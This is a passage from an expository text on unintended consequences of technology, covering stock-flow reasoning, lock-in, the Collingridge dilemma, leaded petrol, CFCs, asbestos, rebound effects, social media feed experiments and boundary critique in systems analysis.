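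Finally, 282 students drew the number of people in the store over time. Only 54 per cent drew the right shape, and 71 per cent of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the rule of thumb that a stock should look like its flow. Someone who applied it to the pollutant would expect the stock to fall when emissions fall. The paper cites experiments in which the vast majority of adults made this mistake about greenhouse gases.

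Other researchers doubt that people lack the concept. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* tested 277 people aged 18 to 75 and attributed the errors largely to the format of the earlier tasks, because slight changes to the format significantly reduced them. Format may also have mattered in Cronin and colleagues' own study, where 69 per cent found the fullest minute with a bar graph and 52 per cent with a line graph, though that difference could be due to chance.

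*Understanding patterns of accumulation* found that asking people to make a forecast before deciding eliminated the bias, but having them read values off the graph did not.

People therefore seem to understand accumulation better than the department store results suggest, but they don't reliably use what they know. This failure still matters for policy because the public usually hears about annual emissions. Officials could also include the accumulated stock in their briefings, and ask readers to predict its level next year before choosing a policy.

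### Lock-in

Someone who interprets the stocks correctly may still find that the technology has become hard to change. Lock-in means that people keep using a technology because leaving it has become too difficult or expensive, even if they would not choose it today.

One cause is increasing returns, a reinforcing loop in which each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. In the 1980s, the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how this can let an early lead decide which technology wins. For example, suppose payment app A is worth 10 to a newcomer, app B is worth 12, and each existing user of an app adds 0.1 to its value. If A starts first and has 50 users, it offers 10 + 5 = 15, while B, with no users, offers 12. The newcomer picks A, although everyone would get 17 if all 50 used B. Newcomers would still have chosen B when A had fewer than 20 users, so A's lead became decisive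 only after it passed that number.

Sunk infrastructure has a similar effect, even when a technology does not improve as more people use it. Suppose an old power station costs 3 million a year to run, and a cleaner one would cost 5 million a year, including repayments on its construction. The owner keeps the old station because the money spent on building it cannot be recovered. With construction repayments included, the old station may have cost 7 million a year when it was new, so nobody would build another. A car is also cheap to keep once bought, which is one reason a national fleet turns over so slowly.

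Habits and skills also accumulate. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had learned it and employers bought machines to suit them. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better rival layout was weak. Their objection also applies to other technologies. Showing that lock-in is doing harm requires comparing the alternatives, including the cost of switching, because a technology's survival does not prove that something better lost.

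### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge combined late evidence and lock-in into a single problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His argument rests on two premises:

1. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot know its harmful effects.
2. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

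If both are true, regulators never have good evidence while control is still easy. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that by the time people properly understand what AI systems do in the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

The premise about knowledge is too strong. A chemist can measure how fast a pollutant breaks down before a factory sells any of it, and the 34 years follow from that measurement. Sometimes people have known enough and carried on anyway, as with leaded petrol, which doctors warned against in the 1920s. The dilemma is most serious for effects that depend on how millions of people will behave.

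The cost of changing a technology late depends on the alternatives as well as on how far the technology has spread. After decades of growth in the use of CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer, industry replaced them in most uses because substitutes were available at an affordable price.

Designers can also affect how hard a technology is to correct. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct when they turn out badly. A country that moves to electronic payments can require shops to keep accepting cash, which makes the move easier to reverse but means that shops and banks have to run two systems. A change can also be less reversible than it looks, since a company can withdraw a software feature overnight without restoring the skills its users have lost.

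Staged release addresses the other half of the dilemma. A developer or regulator lets a few people use the technology and checks for harm before letting more people use it. This produces evidence while the technology is still easy to change, provided the harm appears quickly and at a small scale. The pollutant would pass such a test, because after a five-year trial at full emissions its stock would be 48, well under the level of 100 at which people fall ill. Even if a trial with a tenth of the emissions ran forever, the stock would level off at 50. Braess's link road would also pass a trial with few drivers.

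The dilemma is therefore a matter of degree. For the payment apps, a discovery about A is most useful if it comes before the twentieth user. Regulators can compare how long an effect takes to appear with how fast the technology is spreading. The worst cases combine an effect that is slow to appear with fast adoption.

### Forecasts that change house prices

Forecasting may not get around the delay, because people act on forecasts and can change the outcome by doing so. Researchers call this performative prediction. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions can influence sale prices, which then influence later predictions.

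Suppose a house would sell for £300,000 if nobody had seen an estimate, but a website values it at £320,000. The buyer and seller give the website's figure as much weight as their own judgement and settle on £310,000. When the company compares its estimate with the sale price, it records an error of £10,000. Without the feedback from the estimate to the price, the error would have been £20,000, so the algorithm looks twice as accurate as it is.

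If the company uses £310,000 as its next estimate, the house next sells for £305,000, and the mistake gradually fades. But if buyers and sellers trusted the website completely, the house would sell for £320,000. The company would record no error, and later sales would not reveal the mistake. The buyer would still have paid £20,000 more because of the website's estimate, even if a house is worth whatever someone pays for it. How far actual prices move depends on how much weight people give the estimates, which a company cannot learn by checking its estimates against sales.

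Some forecasts instead prevent the outcome they predict. If an app predicts a jam on one road, enough drivers may take another that the jam never forms. Anyone who judged the app only by whether the jam occurred would count a useful warning as an error.

A similar loop can form in AI development. Text written by language models ends up in public sources that developers use to train later models, and Kolt and colleagues warn that errors and biases could compound from one generation to the next.

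A housing website could measure the influence of its price estimates by hiding them for a random sample of houses and comparing those houses' sale prices with the rest. This would probably understate the effect, because buyers who see no estimate still look at what neighbouring houses sold for, and the estimates have already shifted those prices.

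## Unintended, unanticipated and ignored consequences

An unintended consequence is an outcome that was not the purpose of a decision, whether or not anyone foresaw it. An unanticipated consequence is one that the decision-maker did not foresee. When a product harms people, its makers often call the harm an unintended consequence, which can sound as if nobody saw it coming. But even a harm that appears decades later may have been foreseen. The distinction affects the remedy, because more research does little good if the people in charge already had the research and went ahead anyway.

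### Why people fail to foresee results

The American sociologist Robert Merton opened the modern debate in 1936 with an article called "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He gave five reasons why people who act deliberately fail to foresee the results:

1. They are ignorant of the relevant facts. Merton accepted that this is often unavoidable, since people have to act before they can find everything out.
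2. They make errors with the facts they have, for instance by assuming that what worked last time will work again.
3. They want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider what else may follow.
4. They act on basic values and regard the results as beside the point. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which believers worked hard and lived frugally out of duty, and the wealth they built up then undermined the frugality.
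5. They make a prediction in public, and people respond in ways that stop it coming true, like the drivers who avoid a jam because an app forecast it.

The reasons overlap. If a company never tests its product because a bad result would be expensive, its ignorance results from its interests. Later sociologists have not agreed on a better classification. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, found that some accepted the list, while others extended it, absorbed it into their own schemes or dropped it, mostly without referring to one another's revisions.

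Merton also warned that it is hard to attribute an outcome to an action. He asked how much of the spread of organised crime in the United States was due to Prohibition, which depends on what would have happened without it. Purposes are also hard to establish, because people revise them afterwards. His example was a rider who is thrown from his horse and declares that he was simply dismounting.

### Foreseen but not intended

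Merton wrote "unanticipated", but most social scientists now write "unintended" and treat the words as synonyms. The political scientist Frank de Zwart objected in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015) that this hides a large class of outcomes that decision-makers foresaw and did not want, but accepted for the sake of something else. A dentist who drills a tooth, for example, expects to cause pain but does not intend to.

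If nobody anticipated a harm, the sensible response is better study, through wider testing before release and monitoring afterwards. If the decision-maker foresaw the harm and accepted it, the response has to change the decision-maker's incentives, through liability, taxes or a ban, or give the decision to someone else. When a company has deliberately avoided looking for harm, more study would help, but the company doesn't want to pay for it, so a regulator may have to require the study and keep the company from controlling it.

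In practice, it is hard to say what counts as foreseeing a consequence. Someone predicts almost every disaster, along with many that never happen, and the correct predictions stand out in hindsight. A fair test is whether a warning was specific, came from someone with relevant knowledge, and reached the decision-makers while they could still act on it. Two inventions associated with Thomas Midgley of General Motors (GM) differ greatly on this test.

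### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s GM wanted to stop its new high-performance engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Midgley found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes the warnings that followed. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. The Surgeon General wrote to GM's chairman, Pierre du Pont, that lead poisoning is cumulative and often comes from tiny daily doses. Midgley answered that the company had considered the matter seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

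In 1924 about a dozen workers making the lead additive for petrol died, some after violent hallucinations. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925, where the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public or the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, argued that the additive was safe because it had been sold for 27 months without reported poisonings. A week earlier he had written privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted lead kept away from the public, but feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions.

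That letter is a very clear record of a harm that was anticipated and accepted, while Midgley's reply is closer to not looking for harm.

A government committee then studied 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure and wider use might give a different result, and asked for the research to continue with public money. The Public Health Service never did this research, and for the next 40 years the additive's manufacturer and GM funded and conducted every study of it.

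The experts of 1925 feared slow poisoning with recognisable symptoms. They did not foresee that much of the damage would be lost intelligence in children who seemed healthy. Needleman produced some of the key evidence for this in 1979 by comparing the lead in children's milk teeth with their test scores. But the earlier warnings were specific enough to justify the studies that would have revealed this harm.

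Lead was also not the only option. Midgley had driven a car on a blend with 30 per cent alcohol in 1921 and praised the fuel to other engineers, though he estimated that making alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. By 1925 he and his superior were denying that any alternative existed. Cost was a legitimate reason to prefer lead, but the conference ended after less than seven hours without discussing alternatives, so its participants never weighed cost against the health risk.

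GM finally changed course because its own interests had changed. It had sold its stake in the additive business in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued lead limits in 1973, which the industry fought in court until 1976. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and the last, Algeria, stopped in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's letter.

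Reducing the lead in petrol quickly lowered the amount in people's bodies. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead going into American petrol fell by half and average blood lead by 37 per cent. Among American adults, average blood lead fell from 13.1 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to 0.93 in 2017–20, according to *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*, although lead was also removed from paint, pipes and food cans over that period. Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026), in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, measured lead in hair that Utah residents had kept since childhood. The average fell about a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 2020s. The study had only 47 samples, and the change in petrol doesn't explain the whole decline, because two large lead smelters nearby had also closed.

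The harm from past lead exposure remains. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million living Americans had high lead exposure as small children, and that the population had lost 824 million IQ points by 2015, or about 2.6 points per person.

### CFCs

Midgley's other famous invention, the chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant, was meant to make refrigerators safer. Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues made a CFC that was neither toxic nor flammable, and in 1930 he demonstrated this to fellow chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

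CFCs passed every test that anyone had reason to run at the time. They are safe in a kitchen because they barely react with anything, which also lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone, the gas that shields the surface from that light. The chlorine is not used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

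Nobody in 1930 knew this chemistry or had an instrument that could detect such small traces of gas in the air. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock detected a CFC in the air all across the Atlantic and reported that it posed no conceivable hazard. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified the danger in 1974. Until then, the harm was unanticipated because of ignorance, the first of Merton's reasons.

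A systems thinker might say that someone should have asked in 1930 where such a stable gas would end up. A chemist could have answered that it would accumulate, but predicting the resulting harm required science that did not yet exist, so the realistic gain from asking would have been earlier monitoring.

After 1974 the case of CFCs was more like that of leaded petrol. Manufacturers had a specific warning from competent chemists, but the largest, DuPont, did not commit to ending production until 1988. Governments moved faster than they had over lead. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased CFCs out, in 1987, two years after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole.

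WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third, relative to their levels before the ozone hole, since peaking around 2000. It also cites a 2022 scientific assessment that projects the Antarctic ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2066. These stocks change slowly, like the pollutant that falls by 2 per cent a year.

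Individual years can mislead in either direction. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest in over two decades, with a maximum ozone loss more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). A year later, the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, and adds that the hole would have been even larger without the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Judging the treaty by one season would repeat the attribution mistake that Merton described.

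### Asbestos and the choice of cases

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' health and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings about Environment & Health Hazards* (Gee, 2012) also cites a doctor who told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories were now taking considerable trouble over the dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931 and banned the last forms of asbestos in 1999.

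| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning | 1922 | 1974 | 1898 |
| First binding limits | 1973 (US) | 1978 (US aerosols) | 1931 (UK) |
| Years from warning to limits | 51 | 4 | 33 |
| Ban or phase-out | 2021 (worldwide) | 2010 (nearly all production worldwide) | 1999 (UK) |

Deane had warned about lung damage. Doctors did not firmly link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure, until 1960. Even acting then would have prevented much of the harm. Gee cites an estimate that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have avoided 34,000 of the 56,000 deaths expected between 1969 and 2030.

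All three histories appear in a pair of volumes from the European Environment Agency, the second of which is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The first volume, published in 2001, drew 12 lessons from 14 cases. These included monitoring health and the environment over the long term, comparing a technology with its alternatives, and keeping regulators independent of interested parties. The leaded petrol story supports each of these lessons.

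The cases cannot show how often early warnings are right, because most are what the agency calls false negatives, in which a warning existed and nobody acted in time. The editors chose many of them after the harm was clear. The agency also chose authors who had been substantially involved in their subjects. The lead industry had attacked Needleman, for example, so he knew the dispute unusually well but was also a party to it.

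The second volume did include a study of 88 alleged false alarms, as well as newer risks that were still unresolved. The agency had warned in 2007 that one of these, mobile phone use, might cause head cancers. The evidence so far does not support that warning, as a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between phone use and brain cancer. A regulator who acted on every warning as specific as Clark's would sometimes be wrong, and would have to decide whether the harm from those mistakes was acceptable.

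### The rebound effect

Efficient technology has a side effect that economists have anticipated for a long time. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power would find more uses. The modern measure is the rebound effect, the share of an expected saving that fails to appear:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

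If engineers expect new boilers to save 20 units of energy but the boilers save only 14, the rebound is 1 − 14/20, or 30 per cent. A rebound above 100 per cent means that total energy use went up, as Jevons expected for coal.

Dimitropoulos, Oueslati and Sintek (2018) combined 74 studies of driving and found an average rebound of 10 to 12 per cent in the short run and 26 to 29 per cent in the long run, when people have had time to move house or change jobs. These figures cover only the extra driving. Drivers also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make, and cheaper energy services can make whole industries grow. Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies of such economy-wide effects and concluded that they may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. This estimate is less certain because much of it comes from economic models rather than observed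 behaviour.

The formula counts any shortfall in savings as a rebound, but some shortfalls have other causes. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) studied a home insulation programme in Michigan in which the predicted savings were more than three times the actual ones. The formula gives a rebound of over two-thirds. Yet the researchers found no sign that the insulated homes were significantly warmer, so it is more likely that the engineers' predictions were wrong. Where people do turn up the heating, they benefit from a warmer house, even though less gas is saved.

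Estimates of the rebound effect depend heavily on how much demand would have grown without the efficiency gains. Masanet and colleagues (2020) estimated that the world's data centres did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6 per cent more energy, so energy per unit of computing fell by 84 per cent. If computing would otherwise have stayed at its 2010 level, the expected saving was 84 per cent, the actual saving was minus 6 per cent, and the rebound was 107 per cent. But demand was growing anyway. If it would have quadrupled without the efficiency gains, the rebound was only 12 per cent.

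Estimates for AI face the same problem. Google reported in 2025 that the energy used by a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue that gains like this can encourage enough extra use to cancel the saving, but they rely on mechanisms and parallels rather than a measured percentage. A company could measure the extra use by randomly varying the price or speed of its service and recording how much more people use it.

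### Who answers for a social media feed

A rebound effect depends on both an efficient machine and how people respond to it. Many harms attributed to technology also depend on both the design and people's responses, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for them. Social media feeds are a good case for studying this because researchers can change the design for some people and leave it unchanged for others.

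Most large platforms rank posts by engagement, meaning a program predicts which posts a user will click, share or comment on and shows those first. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that start conversations between people. According to documents the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, the company's researchers later warned that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content. Even if Facebook did not anticipate these effects in 2018, they were no longer unanticipated after that warning.

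Ranking affects what people see. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users in early 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent were hostile to a political out-group, compared with 38 per cent. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

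The effect on what people think is smaller and less consistent. Working with Facebook's owner Meta, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Facebook users spent about a fifth less time on the site and saw much less uncivil content, but they also saw more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. In a companion experiment, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable change in any of eight measures of political attitudes. Critics later pointed out that Meta was using emergency measures against misinformation for part of this period, so the ordinary algorithm may have been worse than the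 one in the experiments.

In a narrower intervention during the 2024 election campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. After ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. This is a small change for one person, but roughly equal to the change across the United States over three years.

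Gauthier and colleagues (2026) report the most informative result for questions of responsibility. They assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues and were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise the topics that Republicans stressed. Polarisation did not change. People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable shift back, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow. This also limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the Meta experiment, which only tested switching the algorithm off.

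All these experiments change the feeds of a few users while everyone else's feeds stay the same. They cannot detect the emergent effects across the whole network when politicians and newspapers learn which posts the algorithm promotes and write accordingly.

Dividing blame into shares that add up to one misdescribes cases where an outcome needs several causes together. It is more practical to ask who could have changed the outcome, what they knew, and what they would have had to give up. The design causes the extra anger in the feed, because the anger disappears when the ranking changes and the users stay the same. The owners, whose advertising income depends on the time people spend, are responsible for choosing to rank by engagement and for continuing to do so after an internal warning. Users choose whom to follow, but they can hardly be held responsible for an influence they cannot see.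 Regulators can require tests and give outside researchers access to the results.

They can also require platforms to offer an alternative feed. European Union law already requires the largest platforms to offer one that does not rely on profiling the user. Judging by the evidence from X, this option would help new users more than people who have used the algorithmic feed for years, unless the platform also helped long-term users review the accounts the algorithm had led them to follow.

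## Where the system ends: choosing the boundary of a study

The experiments on social media feeds could not show how politicians adapt to the algorithm, because they covered only a sample of users. Every study has a system boundary, the line the analyst draws between what to include and what to take as given. No analyst has enough time, money and data to trace every connection, so every study leaves something out, and a side effect outside the boundary cannot appear in the results.

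Suppose a firm receives 1,000 job applications, and its recruiters spend half an hour on each. It buys a program that sorts the applications instantly but requires every applicant to fill in an hour-long questionnaire. A study of the firm alone finds a saving of 500 hours. A study that includes the applicants finds a loss of 500 hours, because the questionnaires take them 1,000 hours. Both studies are accurate, but only the second counts the applicants' time, and no measurement of the program can settle whether a study should count it.

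### Boundary critique

The American systems theorist C. West Churchman wanted analysts to bring more and more of the world into their studies, and to look at a system through the eyes of other people, including its opponents. *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) contrasts this with the approach of Churchman's student Werner Ulrich, who accepts that every study is selective and tries to bring the selection into the open. Ulrich calls this boundary critique.

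Ulrich, in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, sets out twelve questions in four groups. The table shortens them and applies them to the hiring program:

| Group | Questions | Hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? What is the purpose? What counts as an improvement? | The firm counts its recruiters' hours but not the applicants' |
| Power | Who can change the measure of improvement? What do they control? What is beyond their control? | The personnel director can drop the questionnaire but cannot control who applies |
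| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? What knowledge is relevant? What is the guarantee of success? | The firm consulted the software vendor but no rejected applicants |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? How can those people challenge the plan's assumptions? Which ideas of improvement get a hearing? | Nobody speaks for the applicants, and they cannot appeal |

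Ulrich recommends asking each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. Differences between the two answers show where the boundary is in dispute. Facts and values also affect each other. Someone who cares about applicants' time will want to know how long the questionnaire takes, and learning that it takes an hour may lead others to care too.

The questions do not identify the correct boundary, and Ulrich denies that any method could. He sees the choice as a matter of legitimacy that should be decided democratically, once everyone can see what each option leaves out. Legislators sometimes choose a boundary, as the European Union did when it defined systemic risk.

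Ulrich also argues that experts and lay people are equals when they discuss boundaries. His example is a plan to introduce new crops in a poor district of Guyana. A resident can challenge the plan without disproving the experts' forecast, by asking who will have the means and skills to grow the crops. The argument is persuasive when the question is whose losses should count. It is less persuasive when the losses themselves still have to be identified, since no householder in 1930 could have asked whether CFCs would destroy ozone.

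### One hiring program, three boundaries

Suppose the vendor tests the hiring program in isolation. The program recommends 100 of 500 applicants from group A and 100 of 500 from group B. The selection rate is 20 per cent for both groups, so the vendor calls the program fair.

But the firm's recruiters do not follow every recommendation. They interview 90 of the recommended applicants from group A and 60 from group B, which lowers the rates to 18 and 12 per cent. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80 per cent of another's is a warning sign. Group B's rate is 67 per cent of group A's, so a study of the whole firm finds a problem that the vendor's test could not.

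Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe the same difficulty in American courts. Some courts use a program to score how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, but judges follow its recommendations only some of the time. A guarantee about racial disparities in the recommendations may therefore not hold for the judges' decisions, which determine who goes to jail.

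A wider boundary can also make a technology look better. If the recruiters used to interview 18 per cent of group A and 9 per cent of group B, the program has raised the ratio of group B's interview rate to group A's from 50 to 67 per cent. Selbst and colleagues recommend comparing a proposed tool with the human process it would replace, as well as with other tools.

Suppose ten local firms buy the program, and one person applies to all of them. If each firm independently recommended a fifth of its applicants, the chance of rejection by all ten would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If the program gives the same verdict everywhere, the chance is 80 per cent. The real change would be smaller, because firms already tend to agree about which applicants are weak. Each firm still recommends a fifth of its applicants, so nobody could discover the change from one firm's records,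 only from a study that follows applicants across firms.

### Abstraction traps

Computer scientists use abstraction when they describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. Selbst and colleagues argue that researchers who try to make machine learning fair abstract away too much, and they name five traps:

- **Framing:** designers leave out part of the system that has to be fair, such as the judge or the recruiter.
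- **Portability:** designers move a tool to a setting it does not suit. French engineers once sent generators to West Africa without considering how villagers would share them or pay for the electricity, and the generators failed.
- **Formalism:** designers reduce fairness to a formula, although it also depends on procedure and context. Firing a worker can be legal or illegal depending on the reason, even though the outcome is the same.
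- **Ripple effect:** designers overlook how a new tool changes the organisation it enters.
- **Solutionism:** designers overlook answers that need no technology. A court that released everyone charged with a non-violent crime would have less need for risk scores.

The ripple effect trap is the hardest to avoid by testing, because the organisation that needs studying takes its new form only after the tool arrives. The sociologist Stephen Barley observed two hospitals as they introduced CT scanners. The scanners became part of an existing power struggle between radiologists and technicians over who would run the machine and interpret its images. The two hospitals ended up with different divisions of labour around the same kind of machine, so nobody could have predicted either one by inspecting the scanner alone.

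A tool can also change what people in an organisation try to achieve. American criminal law recognises at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A risk score at sentencing measures only how likely someone is to reoffend, and judges who see the score in every case may gradually give the other reasons less weight.

People may also change their behaviour to suit the tool. COMPAS, a risk assessment used in American courts, drew on a questionnaire that asked how many of the defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants who guess the purpose of the question have a reason to lie. If they do, and the designers assumed honest answers, the scores will be wrong.

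Selbst and colleagues present the effects on judges and defendants as plausible risks but do not measure how often they occur. They suggest pilot studies to find out, but note that judges may use scores differently once the scores are familiar. A short pilot could therefore miss the effect, just as a five-year trial would miss the harm from a slowly accumulating pollutant.

They advise designers to work through the traps in reverse, starting with whether to build anything. A designer who starts with the program and then adds more of its surroundings may never ask that question. But leaving things out is not in itself a mistake. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that systems made of people and machines also rely on abstraction. A recruiter, for example, could not do the job without ignoring most facts about each applicant.

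### Wicked problems

The planning scholars Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that social policy deals with "wicked" problems, whereas science developed to deal with "tame" ones. A tame problem, such as solving an equation, has a clear statement and a recognisable solution. They listed ten features of wicked problems, which fit technology policy to different degrees:

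| Feature | Fit with technology policy |
|---|---|
| No definitive statement of the problem | Good: applicants and recruiters define unfair hiring differently |
| No point at which the work is finished | Good: users keep adapting |
| Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Partial: whether a rule lowered blood lead is a factual question, but whether it was worth the cost is not |
| No immediate or final test of a solution | Partial: blood lead fell within years, but effects on children last for decades |
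| Every attempt has lasting consequences | Varies: it was true of leaded petrol, but a platform can test a new feed on a few users |
| No complete list of solutions | Good: someone can usually propose another design or rule |
| Every problem is essentially unique | Poor: slow accumulation made both lead and CFCs dangerous |
| Every problem is a symptom of another | Often good: unequal hiring may reflect unequal schooling |
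| The choice of explanation determines the remedy | Good: blaming the program leads to new software, while blaming the recruiters leads to training |
| Planners have no right to be wrong | Not a description: it is a demand that planners answer for the harm they cause |

The policy experts surveyed in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* saw few, if any, policy problems with all the attributes of a wicked problem, although individual attributes could still help in understanding a problem. *Problematizing 'wickedness'* rejects the concept itself, arguing that the policy sciences already had better ways of describing public problems.

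Checking the features one at a time is more useful. A regulator who can easily reverse an attempt should run trials, even if nobody agrees on how to state the problem. Rittel and Webber's claim that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is "bound to fail" is also too strong for technology. Measurements of lead in blood and milk teeth established that lead from petrol was getting into people, though they did not determine how much governments should spend on cleaner petrol.

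The feature of wicked problems that bears most directly on boundaries is that they have no finishing point. Rittel and Webber observed that planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience. These reasons are unrelated to whether the study has covered the effects that matter.

### Popper: nobody can study a whole

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944), the philosopher Karl Popper separated two meanings of "whole". One is a thing's organised structure, which distinguishes a tune from a random series of notes. Popper did not object to studying this. The other is the totality of a thing's properties and relations, which nobody can study because describing anything means selecting some aspects of it. He accused holists of using the first meaning to make the study of wholes in the second sense sound scientific.

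He also argued that nobody can control a whole society, because each new control creates new social relations that would need controlling. Anyone who tries to rebuild a society all at once loses the ability to learn from mistakes. If a government changes schools, taxes and housing in the same year and crime rises, it cannot tell which change was responsible. Popper preferred piecemeal reform, in which people make small changes and watch for unwanted results.

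In reply, Ulrich concedes that studying everything is impossible. He and Reynolds present boundary critique as a defence against "holistic pretensions" and drop the claim to see the whole system. This answers Popper's point about description, but it means giving up Churchman's ambition and rejecting consultants' promises of a total view.

Systems thinkers can also reply that small reforms have boundaries of their own. Braess's link road, for example, would pass a trial with few drivers. Popper's method works best when reformers also ask what will be different at full scale.

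### Hoos: political choices in technical form

In the mid-1960s California hired aerospace companies to apply systems analysis to crime, waste, transport and information storage, and later to welfare. The state wanted new ideas, but it also wanted to keep its engineers employed through expected cuts in defence work. The sociologist Ida Hoos studied the results and reports in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (1967) that one company had six months to work out how to cope with crime, and that some of the "demography specialists" had at best taken the subject as an undergraduate minor.

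Hoos (1968), in *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems*, argues that a welfare system has no neutral definition. An analyst can define it to include the failures of schools, hospitals and employers, or to focus on the inadequacy of individuals. The first definition points towards creating jobs and the second towards supervising claimants, so choosing between them means taking a political side before collecting any data. Hoos adds that where a study starts and stops usually depends on the budget, and that no rule determines whose costs and whose benefits to count.

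The technical form of a study then hides these choices. Officials can justify a position by choosing which data to include, and few people feel able to argue with a computer model. An agency head who commissions a study can publicise welcome findings and withhold unwelcome ones. In *Futurology and the future of systems analysis*, a chapter of her 1972 book, Hoos concludes that the techniques are not "appropriate to deal with problems which are essentially human and social". The revised edition of the book, *Systems Analysis in Public Policy*, extends the criticism to technology assessment.

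Hoos writes as a polemicist and does not show that governments decide less politically without analysis. She found that the California studies varied in quality, and that sanitary engineers could handle parts of the waste problem confidently because they knew the subject. But her argument about definitions does not depend on how good the analysts are.

Quade (1969), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, accepted part of the criticism in *The Systems Approach and Public Policy*. He wanted analysts to adapt their methods to political considerations and draw on several disciplines. These changes would help with the unqualified specialists but would not stop a client from choosing a convenient boundary. Ulrich's answer is better on that point because it makes the analyst state the choice, as in "the program saves 500 hours if applicants' time does not count". But his twelve questions do not require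 the client to publish that sentence. An agency that controls both the money and the data can still avoid the question, so outsiders also need enough access to repeat the study with a different boundary.

### When to stop widening

Another common complaint is that the claim "everything is connected" rules nothing out. If every study omits something, a critic can dismiss any study for its omissions. A company facing a ban can demand ever wider research before anyone acts. After an accident, an analyst can always find some chain of connections that leads to it, but this doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

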